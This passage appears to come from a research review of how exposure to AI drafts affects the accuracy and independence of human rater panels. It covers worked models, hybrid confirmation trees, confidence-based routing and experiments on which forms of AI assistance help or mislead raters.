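Whether seeing the draft helps depends on the size of the panel. In this example, a single rater gains six points, and a panel of three gains about two (from 78.4% to 80.6%). A panel of five loses two, and a panel of nine loses almost nine (from 90.1% to 81.4%). The accuracy of exposed panels peaks at about 81.6% with five to seven raters, then falls towards 80%, the accuracy of the draft. When the draft is wrong, each exposed rater is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to endorse the mistake.

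The copying rate matters as well:

| Copying rate | One rater's accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of raters | Majority of five | Limit for very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 70% | 0 | 5.0 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.03 | 4.4 | 84.8% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0.13 | 3.3 | 83.6% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 0.32 | 2.2 | 81.6% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 80.3% | 80% |
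| 1 | 80% | 1 | 1.0 | 80.0% | 80% |

A little copying helps a panel of five, which does better than five blind raters as long as the copying rate is below about 0.38. Very large panels can tolerate less copying. Karge and colleagues' condition for their guarantee amounts here to a copying rate below about 0.29. Below that rate, each rater is still more likely than not to be right when the draft is wrong, so adding raters brings the majority ever closer to being certainly right. Above it, the majority of a very large panel repeats the draft.

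These losses depend heavily on how accurate the draft is. At a copying rate of 0.6, if the draft were right 83% of the time instead of 80%, a panel of five that had seen it would do slightly better than a blind panel. If the draft were right 90% of the time, the exposed panel would also be right 90% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the blind panel.

Copying is also random in the model, whereas real raters may copy mostly when they are unsure. Suppose that each rater knows the answer 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, which again gives 70% accuracy alone. If raters copy the draft exactly when they would have guessed, the copying rate is still 0.6, but individual accuracy rises to 88% and the majority of five reaches 86.3%. Seeing the draft therefore helps the panel, but the panel is slightly less accurate than one of its members. When the draft is wrong, each rater has a 40% chance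 of knowing the answer, but the chance that at least three of the five know it is only 32%.

### How much five endorsements are worth

Seeing the draft has a larger effect on the strength of agreement as evidence. If all five raters endorse the draft, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely five endorsements are when the draft is right than when it is wrong.

Five blind raters all endorse a correct draft with probability 0.7⁵ (16.8%) and a wrong one with probability 0.3⁵ (0.24%), so five endorsements favour the draft by 69 to 1. Sasahara and colleagues' formula for a unanimous panel gives the same odds. For exposed raters, the probabilities are 0.88⁵ (52.8%) and 0.72⁵ (19.3%), so five endorsements favour the draft by only 2.7 to 1, little more than the 2.3 to 1 from a single blind endorsement. Someone who knew that exposed raters are right 76% of the time, but treated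 them as independent, would arrive at 318 to 1, which is even further off than the naive count.

These ratios measure only the evidence from the votes. Before anyone voted, the draft had an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. After five exposed endorsements the odds are about 11 to 1, so roughly one in twelve unanimously approved drafts is wrong. A developer who treated the votes as blind would expect fewer than one in 250 to be wrong.

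In this model, raters who copy the draft never reject it, so anyone who rejects it must have relied on their own judgement. An exposed rejection therefore counts against the draft as much as a blind one, by 0.28 to 0.12, or 2.3 to 1. An exposed endorsement counts in its favour by only 1.2 to 1, but an ordinary vote count gives the two equal weight.

Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. They suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent voters of equal ability would. Fewer splits than expected may be a sign of dependence, but easy questions also produce few splits.

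### Experiments with AI advice

Data from real people show the same pattern as the five-rater example. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike, so they lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. In simulations based on these data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. The researchers suggest tailoring the advice to each person, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their simulations.

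He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, got a more encouraging result from 576 medical novices at a hospital in China, who classified lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant. In the first of two experiments, some novices saw an AI's estimate of the probability of cancer, along with the features of the nodule, while they diagnosed 30 scans. They were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who never had the AI. The researchers then combined individual diagnoses to simulate committees of three that decided by majority vote. These committees were right 82.6% of the time with the AI and 70.5% without it, so they gained more from exposure than individuals did.

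He and colleagues also calculated how accurate each committee would have been if its members' errors had been independent. Shared errors lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in the unaided committees and by only 2.3 in the AI-assisted ones. The novices' errors were not independent even without AI. They had all attended the same lecture, and some scans probably mislead any beginner. An AI that reads such scans correctly can remove a shared error.

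The novices also rejected the AI's advice two-thirds of the time on the five scans, out of 30, that it got wrong. In the five-rater example, exposed raters reject a wrong draft only 28% of the time. A majority vote tends to correct the AI's mistakes when raters reject them more than half the time. Committees of three from the group that had the AI during both training and diagnosis were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the AI itself. It is hard to say how far this would carry over to written answers, because the novices could always see the scan and received a probability rather than an argument. If some of the AI's wrong answers were close calls, its advice on those scans would also have been weak.

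The second experiment tested how novices performed after the AI's help ended. One group of 80 novices diagnosed 15 scans with the AI and then 15 without it, while a control group worked alone throughout. On the last 15 scans, the group that had used the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the control group. Simulated committees from the AI group reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for those from the control group. Shared errors lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in the AI group's committees and by 5.2 points in the control group's.

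He and colleagues report that common errors also fell. When a novice in the control group misdiagnosed a scan, an average of 31.9 others in the group had made the same mistake, compared with 18.4 in the group that had used the AI. Much of this drop occurred because mistakes were rarer. In both groups, if one novice got a scan wrong, a second was nearly twice as likely as usual to get it wrong too (40% compared with 22% in the control group, and 23% compared with 12% in the AI group), so mistakes were about as concentrated on particular scans with the AI as without it. The correlation implied by these figures still fell, from about 0.23 to 0.12, so the committees did benefit.

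A third group saw the AI's estimates only during a training workshop. They became more accurate than the control group (82.4%), but shared errors lowered their committees' accuracy slightly more, by 5.8 points. Learning from an AI does not by itself make people's errors more independent. The final verdicts in both of these groups were blind, because nobody saw the AI's estimate for the scan they were judging. The second experiment is therefore evidence that an AI can teach raters, and only the first shows what happens when raters see its judgment of the item they are rating.

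### Do shared AI errors reach human crowds?

A rating interface can show every rater the same draft. Outside such interfaces, people choose whether to consult an AI and which one to use. If different models made different mistakes, these choices would keep people's judgments somewhat independent.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). However, some correlation would appear even if the models reasoned quite differently, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

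Spiro then looked for these errors in the forecasts of the site's human users. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast shortly before the release with its forecast in early 2023. The crowd had moved towards the AI models' forecasts, but its movement towards the actual outcomes explained most of this shift. The remaining shift was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

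This is weak evidence that the crowd was unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The AI forecasts also came from models released after early 2023, so the forecasters could not have consulted them. And Metaculus users are unusually skilled. The crowd's Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best AI model, so its members had little reason to copy an AI, unlike raters who can't judge an answer unaided.

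Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, the human crowd already tended to be overoptimistic on much the same topics as the AI models (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). Models may have picked up such biases from human writing. If so, blind raters will sometimes make the same mistake as an AI draft they have never seen, which complicates the comparison between blind and exposed panels.

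To include this in the five-rater example, suppose that each rater alone is right 75% of the time when the draft is right but only 50% of the time when it is wrong, which still averages 70%. The majority of five blind raters is then right 81.7% of the time, and the majority of five exposed raters 80.5%. Both panels do worse than before, and exposure lowers accuracy by only about one point because the blind raters were already less independent.

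### When the panel's verdict becomes the answer key

Developers often treat a panel's majority verdict as the right answer and measure a model against it. If the raters saw that model's output first, the measurement is partly circular.

In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, which had 410 annotators in all, highlighted suggestions raised unanimous acceptance of GPT-4's tags from 8% to 38%. Similarly, in the five-rater example, the share of drafts that all five raters endorse rises from 13% when they are blind to 46% when they are exposed, while the majority becomes slightly less accurate. Greater agreement can therefore come with worse labels. In a task as subjective as tagging, it can also come with better ones, because some of GPT-4's tags may have been good readings that unaided annotators overlooked.

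Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and superfluous tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority verdicts of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, whose suggestions went to a separate group, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores came entirely from changes in the human labels.

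Circular labels can also change what researchers conclude about the world. Unaided annotators found four passages in which people said they had based their decision about vaccination on data, making this the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

In the five-rater example we know the right answers, so we can compare such a score with the truth. The AI is right 80% of the time, but it would score 96% if developers graded it against the majority of five exposed raters, because the panel usually repeats the AI's mistakes. With a very large exposed panel it would score 100%. A blind panel's score would also be misleading. The AI would score only 70%, because the blind majority makes its own mistakes and would often mark a correct answer wrong.

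The exposed labels can also lead developers to rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a second AI is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first AI or the raters. It would score 75% against the exposed panel's labels, far below the less accurate model whose drafts the raters had seen. Against the blind panel's labels, it would score 77% and the first AI 70%, which are both too low but in the right order.

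## Is it better to collect human and AI verdicts separately and combine them afterwards?

In the five-rater example, showing the raters an AI draft lowered the accuracy of their majority verdict from 83.7% to 81.6%. Hiding the draft avoids that loss, but ignoring it entirely discards an answer that is right 80% of the time. A developer can instead collect the raters' verdicts without showing them the draft, then add the AI's answer when counting the votes.

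If the raters split three to two, the odds that the majority is right are only 2.3 to 1, so the AI's answer should decide, because its odds of being right are 4 to 1. If they split four to one, the majority's odds are 12.7 to 1 and it should overrule the AI. With this rule, the final verdict is right 88.1% of the time, with the same raters and AI as before.

Most of this gain disappears if the raters and the AI find the same questions hard. In the variant where each rater is right 75% of the time when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong, the rule is right 82.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the blind majority without the AI (81.7%).

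### Three orders of work

In AI-first work, raters see the AI's view before they judge. They can learn from it, but nobody can tell afterwards what they would have said alone. In answer-first work, raters record a verdict, then see the AI's view and may revise. This keeps a record of the verdict they reached alone, though the AI's view may influence the final one. With fully separate verdicts, neither side sees the other's, and a fixed rule combines them. Neither judgement influences the other, but raters don't see the AI's argument even when they would have recognised it as a good one.

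Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, models similar arrangements for teams of people and AI agents. Two reviewers may agree because one copied the other or because both made the same mistake independently. The public record can look the same either way, but hiding the verdicts prevents only the copying. Wang also points out that the time a review was published doesn't show what the reviewer had read by then, so a team that wants to know which verdicts were blind also has to record what each reviewer had seen.

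The AI must not see the human's answer either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 US physicians on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the answer-first group, physicians pasted in the case and their own answers, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had seen only the case, its list matched a physician's initial three in 3% of cases. An AI that has seen the human's answer may therefore partly repeat it.

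Some workflows keep human and AI verdicts separate at first and show raters the AI's output only in disputed cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live study in which human readers could not see the AI's opinion during routine reading. If they decided not to recall a woman for further tests and the AI disagreed, senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marked regions visible.

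### Does answering first protect raters?

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals. Participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting substitute that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

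When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals, compared with 27% for those with forcing and 8% for those with immediate advice, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost with immediate advice.

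Overall accuracy at this step hardly changed (57% with forcing and 56% without). Since people did better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse on the rest, by about five points if we take the averages at face value. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

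Later tests have produced conflicting results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues report that physicians were most accurate when they received AI advice after making their own initial diagnosis. These physicians were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice than those who received it together with the clinical information. Similarly, Yan found that trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better if they had answered first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

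Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, which averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the answer-first group. But the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. This may be because the answer-first group got worse advice, since the AI had seen their answers and partly echoed them.

Answering first can also make people cling to their answer. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports research with experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late AI input makes contradictions more noticeable and can threaten experts' professional identity, especially among senior ones. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered, read a language model's analysis and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 59% of cases their beliefs did not change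 at all. People are often right not to change their minds, so this figure alone doesn't prove stubbornness. Stronger evidence comes from research on a rule under which the person who gave the first answer no longer decides whether to revise it.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a rule for questions with two possible answers:

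1. One human and the AI judge the item separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second human judges the item without seeing the AI's view, and that verdict is final.

Let h be the chance that a human is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If all verdicts are independent, then:

accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first human is wrong. If each human is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%.

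The result is the same as a majority vote among the two humans and the AI. If the first two votes agree, a third can't change the outcome, and if they disagree, the third decides. This is true even if the votes are correlated, although the formula then gives the wrong accuracy.

The tree uses a second human only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens 38% of the time in this example, so it averages 1.38 human verdicts per item. A majority of three humans would be right only 78.4% of the time and would average 2.42 verdicts per item, even if the third person judged only when the first two disagreed. Confidence-based routing can save more work by using the AI's verdict where its confidence is high and human verdicts elsewhere, but with the tree, at least one human has independently reached every final answer.

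Developers can also adjust the tree if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If approving a false answer does more harm than rejecting a true one, they can require the AI to be more confident before it votes to approve. At the extreme, the AI always votes to reject, and an answer passes only if both humans approve it.

The corresponding formula for one human who receives advice comes from *Beyond AI advice*, by largely the same team:

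accuracy with advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × H

Among cases where the AI contradicts the person's own answer, H is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and F is how often they switch when it is wrong. The formula assumes that people never change an answer that the AI agrees with.

The two formulas differ only in how disagreements are settled. Someone who receives advice has to weigh their own answer against the AI's, whereas the tie-breaker in the tree just answers the question. In the datasets the team analysed, people switched to opposing advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If the people in the example did the same, accuracy with advice would be 75.4%, about seven points lower than with the tree.

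### Tests on existing data

Berger and colleagues first compared the tree with the majority verdict of three people, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was more accurate on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44% fewer human verdicts. It also did better than groups of 15 people. But in every dataset the AI alone was more accurate than the tree.

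With independent verdicts, the tree is more accurate than the AI only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a human's odds. Humans who are right 70% of the time have odds of 2.33 to 1, so they can improve on an AI with odds of up to 5.4 to 1, or about 84.5% accuracy. The limit is lower if humans and the AI make the same mistakes. In the variant where they find the same questions hard, the tree is right exactly 80% of the time, no more often than the AI.

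Humans can still improve on a stronger AI if they know different things and the combining rule accounts for who is more reliable. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined over 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models. It weighted each source by its past accuracy and gave more credit to diagnoses near the top of a list. The combined groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38% of cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the human contribution might be smaller now. Unlike the tree, which needs a choice between two options, this method also works for open-ended answers.

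*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with people who received AI advice. It covers 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on medical images, misinformation, online reviews and rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all 10, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), though in four datasets the interval for the gain included zero.

In three of the ten datasets, people answered, saw the AI's view and could then revise their answer. The tree beat their final verdicts by 5.8 points for rearrest, 4.6 for deepfakes and 4.7 for skin lesions, although the skin lesion estimate is very imprecise. This is the most direct evidence that combining separate verdicts can work better than letting people revise their own after seeing the AI's.

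The evidence is weaker when the AI explains its advice. The researchers made 16 comparisons of this kind, and the tree was ahead in 11, behind in three and roughly level in two. They counted it as ahead when its lead was more likely than not to exceed one percentage point. In seven of those 11 comparisons, the 95% interval included zero. In three others, participants saw the AI's explanation, such as highlighted words, but not its verdict, so they lacked information that the tree used. In the remaining one, the tree outperformed dermatologists who saw both the AI's diagnosis and its reasons, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

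### Why tie-breakers do better than advised people

The tree's advantage comes from cases where the first human disagrees with the AI, which made up about a third of all cases in the ten datasets. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in those cases.

| Who settled the disagreement | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing AI advice | 34% | 80% |
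| A second person, judging separately | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI about twice as often.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to people being poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. But the averages in the table suggest that tie-breakers were hardly better at this. Their d' was about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the people who received advice. The values of c differed much more, at about −0.3 for tie-breakers and +0.6 for advised people. The tree seems to have gained mainly because it followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Averaging over ten datasets may hide differences in d', but on these figures, advised people would have done about as well as the tree if they had been more willing to change their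 minds.

Always following the AI would also have done about as well. When the AI and the person disagreed, the AI was right 62% of the time (21 of every 34 cases) and, by the rates in the table, so were tie-breakers. Advised people were right only 52% of the time. On average, the tree recovered what people lost by ignoring good advice, but it did little better than the AI alone.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree's gains in those cases outweighed its losses. But developers often collect human verdicts to find an AI's mistakes, and a method with higher average accuracy can be worse at that. When the AI is wrong, the tree is right only if both humans are. If each human is right 70% of the time and their verdicts are independent, the tree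 is right in 49% of those cases.

The tree also used more human work in this comparison. It needed a tie-breaker in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised people worked alone. Nobody tested how those people would have done if they could also call on a colleague.

The tie-breaker's accuracy matters too. When the researchers paired people with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice, but it did 5.6 to 17 points better with one from the most accurate third. They suggest saving the best experts for breaking ties, since most cases don't need a tie-breaker.

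### Real tie-breakers

The researchers simulated the tree's results by pairing verdicts that people had already given without AI, so no one in these datasets broke a tie. A real tie-breaker may know that the case is disputed and which side the AI took. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that such simulations may also underestimate how often humans and AI disagree, and therefore how much extra work those disagreements create.

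In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with an AI from Google, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women in England. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then arbitrated the cases that each screening center would normally send for arbitration. These arbitrators saw the AI's assessment, unlike the tie-breakers in the tree.

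The final decisions were about as accurate as those of the all-human workflow. The number of initial human readings fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53%. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, as in the tree, arbitrations more than doubled. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 40%.

Arbitration removed many of the AI's false alarms, but also most of its early warnings. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors found only at the next screening round, up to three years later. With two human readers, the figure was 13%. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.1% with the AI and 5.5% with two human readers. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

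Some of these decisions were reasonable. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI was right to recommend recall but had marked the wrong place. For another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still rejected its warning. Tie-breakers in the simulation usually sided with the AI when it was correct, but real ones may do this far less often when they can't see what the AI has found.

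### When raters can't do the task alone

A tie-breaker who doesn't see the AI's view has to answer the question unaided. In one of the ten datasets, the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People were right only 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With these figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, because its tie-breaker does little better than chance. All three of the tree's losses to explained advice came from this task. In the largest loss, people who saw the AI's verdict and knew how accurate it was did six points better than the tree, because they could defer to the AI when they couldn't judge the reviews themselves.

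The same problem would arise with many of the hard questions that scalable oversight is meant for. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, unaided people were 55% accurate and the model was 75% accurate. A tree combining their verdicts would reach about 67% if errors were independent, compared with the 71% that people reached after questioning the model. Collecting verdicts separately protects what raters know from the AI's influence, but these raters knew too little for that protection to outweigh the loss of what they learned by questioning the model. They would need help with the task before their separate verdicts could improve on the model's.

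## What help can raters be shown without simply deferring to it?

Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's report to find out which parts improve human verdicts. Across all 1,918 sentences in their test, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers focused on sentences where the AI was unsure, because they planned to use human verdicts only for those.

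### Sending only the doubtful items to people

Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that gave this verdict. In confidence-based routing, they used the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's verdict otherwise.

People decided 280 sentences under this rule, about 15% of the total. On these the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain follows from a simple formula:

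gain from routing = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

Here it is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 30 sentences. On the other 1,638 sentences, the overall figures imply that the AI was right 92% of the time and the human majority 82%, so on average people did not improve on the AI there. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, which tends to make it look better than it is, but many other thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone.

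### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues then gave the less certain sentences to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help from the AI. Eight saw different selections from its output, and the tenth saw full arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy side by side.

Only one kind of help significantly raised accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Raters were right 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results along with short verbatim quotations it had picked out as evidence. The paper reports the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% beside a chart and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower figure fits that group's separate scores on sentences the AI got right and wrong, so the gain was probably six points rather than four. Search results without the quotations hardly helped (68.7%).

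The table shows the discrimination (d') and acceptance tendency (c) calculated for three of the groups. "Accepting" here means reaching the same verdict as the AI, whether or not the rater had seen the AI's verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
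| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

(The paper doesn't state the 45%, but the other two figures in that row imply it.) Evidence made raters' verdicts track the truth better and moved them only slightly towards the AI's. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements moved the verdicts much further towards the AI's and removed most of the improvement in discrimination. These additions helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, which was almost 40% of the time on these sentences.

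Raters who saw the AI's overall judgement together with its confidence also did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw only the judgement did worse too, but the difference just missed significance. All the assisted groups had read several warnings that the AI could mislead them, so warnings did not prevent over-reliance. Paying for accuracy didn't prevent it either. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus, unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and judgements still followed it when it was wrong.

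Raters who read the two opposed cases did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong and no better when it was right, so the cases avoided over-reliance but did not help. These raters' overall accuracy was 64.9%. Two-sided explanations of exam answers had more encouraging results. However, the AI here had not been trained to argue both sides, and many raters may have skipped the two cases because together they were twice as long as any other kind of help.

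The result for evidence is weaker than its place in the paper suggests. Its p-value was 0.023, but with nine kinds of help compared against the unaided group, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low almost a fifth of the time. Evidence also did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds of help. In the version with the bonus, raters with evidence were right 72.4% of the time and unaided raters 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. Every kind of help made raters slower, and bare search results slowed them most.

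### What happened as raters gained practice

The paper's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from routing in which the human raters saw evidence. Routing with unaided raters reached 89.3%, but their verdicts came from the first wave of the study, when they were new to the task. For the assisted condition, Jain and colleagues needed more verdicts per sentence and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part again. On the doubtful sentences, the assisted raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% of the time by majority vote.

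In a later wave, practised raters did nearly as well without help as raters who saw evidence. Individual unaided raters now judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Routing with their majority verdicts reached 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for raters who saw evidence, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Practice could explain most of the improvement that seemed to come from evidence in the earlier comparison. The number of votes may explain some of the rest. The experiment behind the 91.3% averaged 6.4 verdicts per sentence before the researchers trimmed them to match the first wave, while the later one averaged only 3.6.

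Some of the practised raters had used the assistant before. They may have learned from it how to check a claim, much as the medical novices who trained with an AI later read scans better without it. If so, the evidence had a lasting benefit that would not show up in the last comparison, because the unaided group shared it.

Showing raters all of the AI's evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence became harmful in the later wave. Raters who saw all of this were right 70.0% of the time on the doubtful sentences, four percentage points less than unaided raters. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so as raters improved, moving towards its view could lower their accuracy more.

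Routing itself survives all this. It beat the AI alone with new raters and with practised ones, although both waves used the same sentences and the same AI confidence scores, so it still needs a test on fresh material. Evidence probably helps people who are new to a task, by a few points. The case against showing the AI's judgement with its confidence is stronger, because Jain and colleagues found harm from the combination in both waves that tested it. (Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by now, and a stronger one would leave people fewer sentences to correct.)

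### Evidence without a verdict in other experiments

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a similar choice with 162 people in the United States. Participants checked answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 70% of the answers were right. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

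People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, those with the article 71.5%, and those with the paragraphs 64.7%. Given each group's accuracy, this means people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the paragraphs. The explanation made people readier to accept answers (c was about −1.2 with the explanation, −0.35 with the article and −0.1 with the paragraphs) but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d' was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups).

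Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (80.8% with the explanation, 85.7% with the article and 83.1% with the paragraphs). Most answers were right, and people with the explanation accepted nearly all of those. A developer who looked only at accuracy and speed might well choose the explanations, because they cut the time per answer from 46 seconds to 25, compared with 33 for the paragraphs.

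Part of the effect may come from how the researchers introduced the explanation. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes produced an argument against a wrong answer anyway. Participants might have been warier if they had been told about the instruction.

Passages that cover too little of the evidence can lead to under-reliance. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the three paragraphs accepted fewer answers than those with the full article, and their accuracy was somewhat lower, though not significantly so. Three paragraphs can confirm a place name, but they may not show whether a list of threats to a species is complete. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who could not fully check an answer preferred to reject it.

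Raters may also read less of the evidence when they are given an explanation with it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to check, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two source texts they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Of the people given no further explanation, 83% opened every text, compared with 55 to 57% of those who also had a written explanation.

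The explanations nevertheless made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all groups, people used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence available. However, everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, the combination that did harm in Google DeepMind's study. Because nobody judged the claims without the verdict, the experiment can't show how many mistakes it caused. Caution was also easy, because the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research" rather than to give the opposite answer.

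### When confidence does not show who is right

Routing may work unusually well for fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers 1,886 items on general knowledge, reasoning, web research, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving someone. The researchers tested routing on 952 items, after setting aside a set of questions the AI answered almost perfectly. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rules were right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over GPT-5-mini alone.

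That gain of 0.4 points is about four items, three of them web research questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the result is compatible with no gain. Yet people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy, and the actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

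Part of the trouble was that questions where the AI had low confidence were usually hard for people too. On the 122 test items where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the unaided human majority 35.2%. By the formula above, sending all these items to people would have lowered accuracy slightly. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, beat the AI by almost 11 points on the sentences where its confidence was low.

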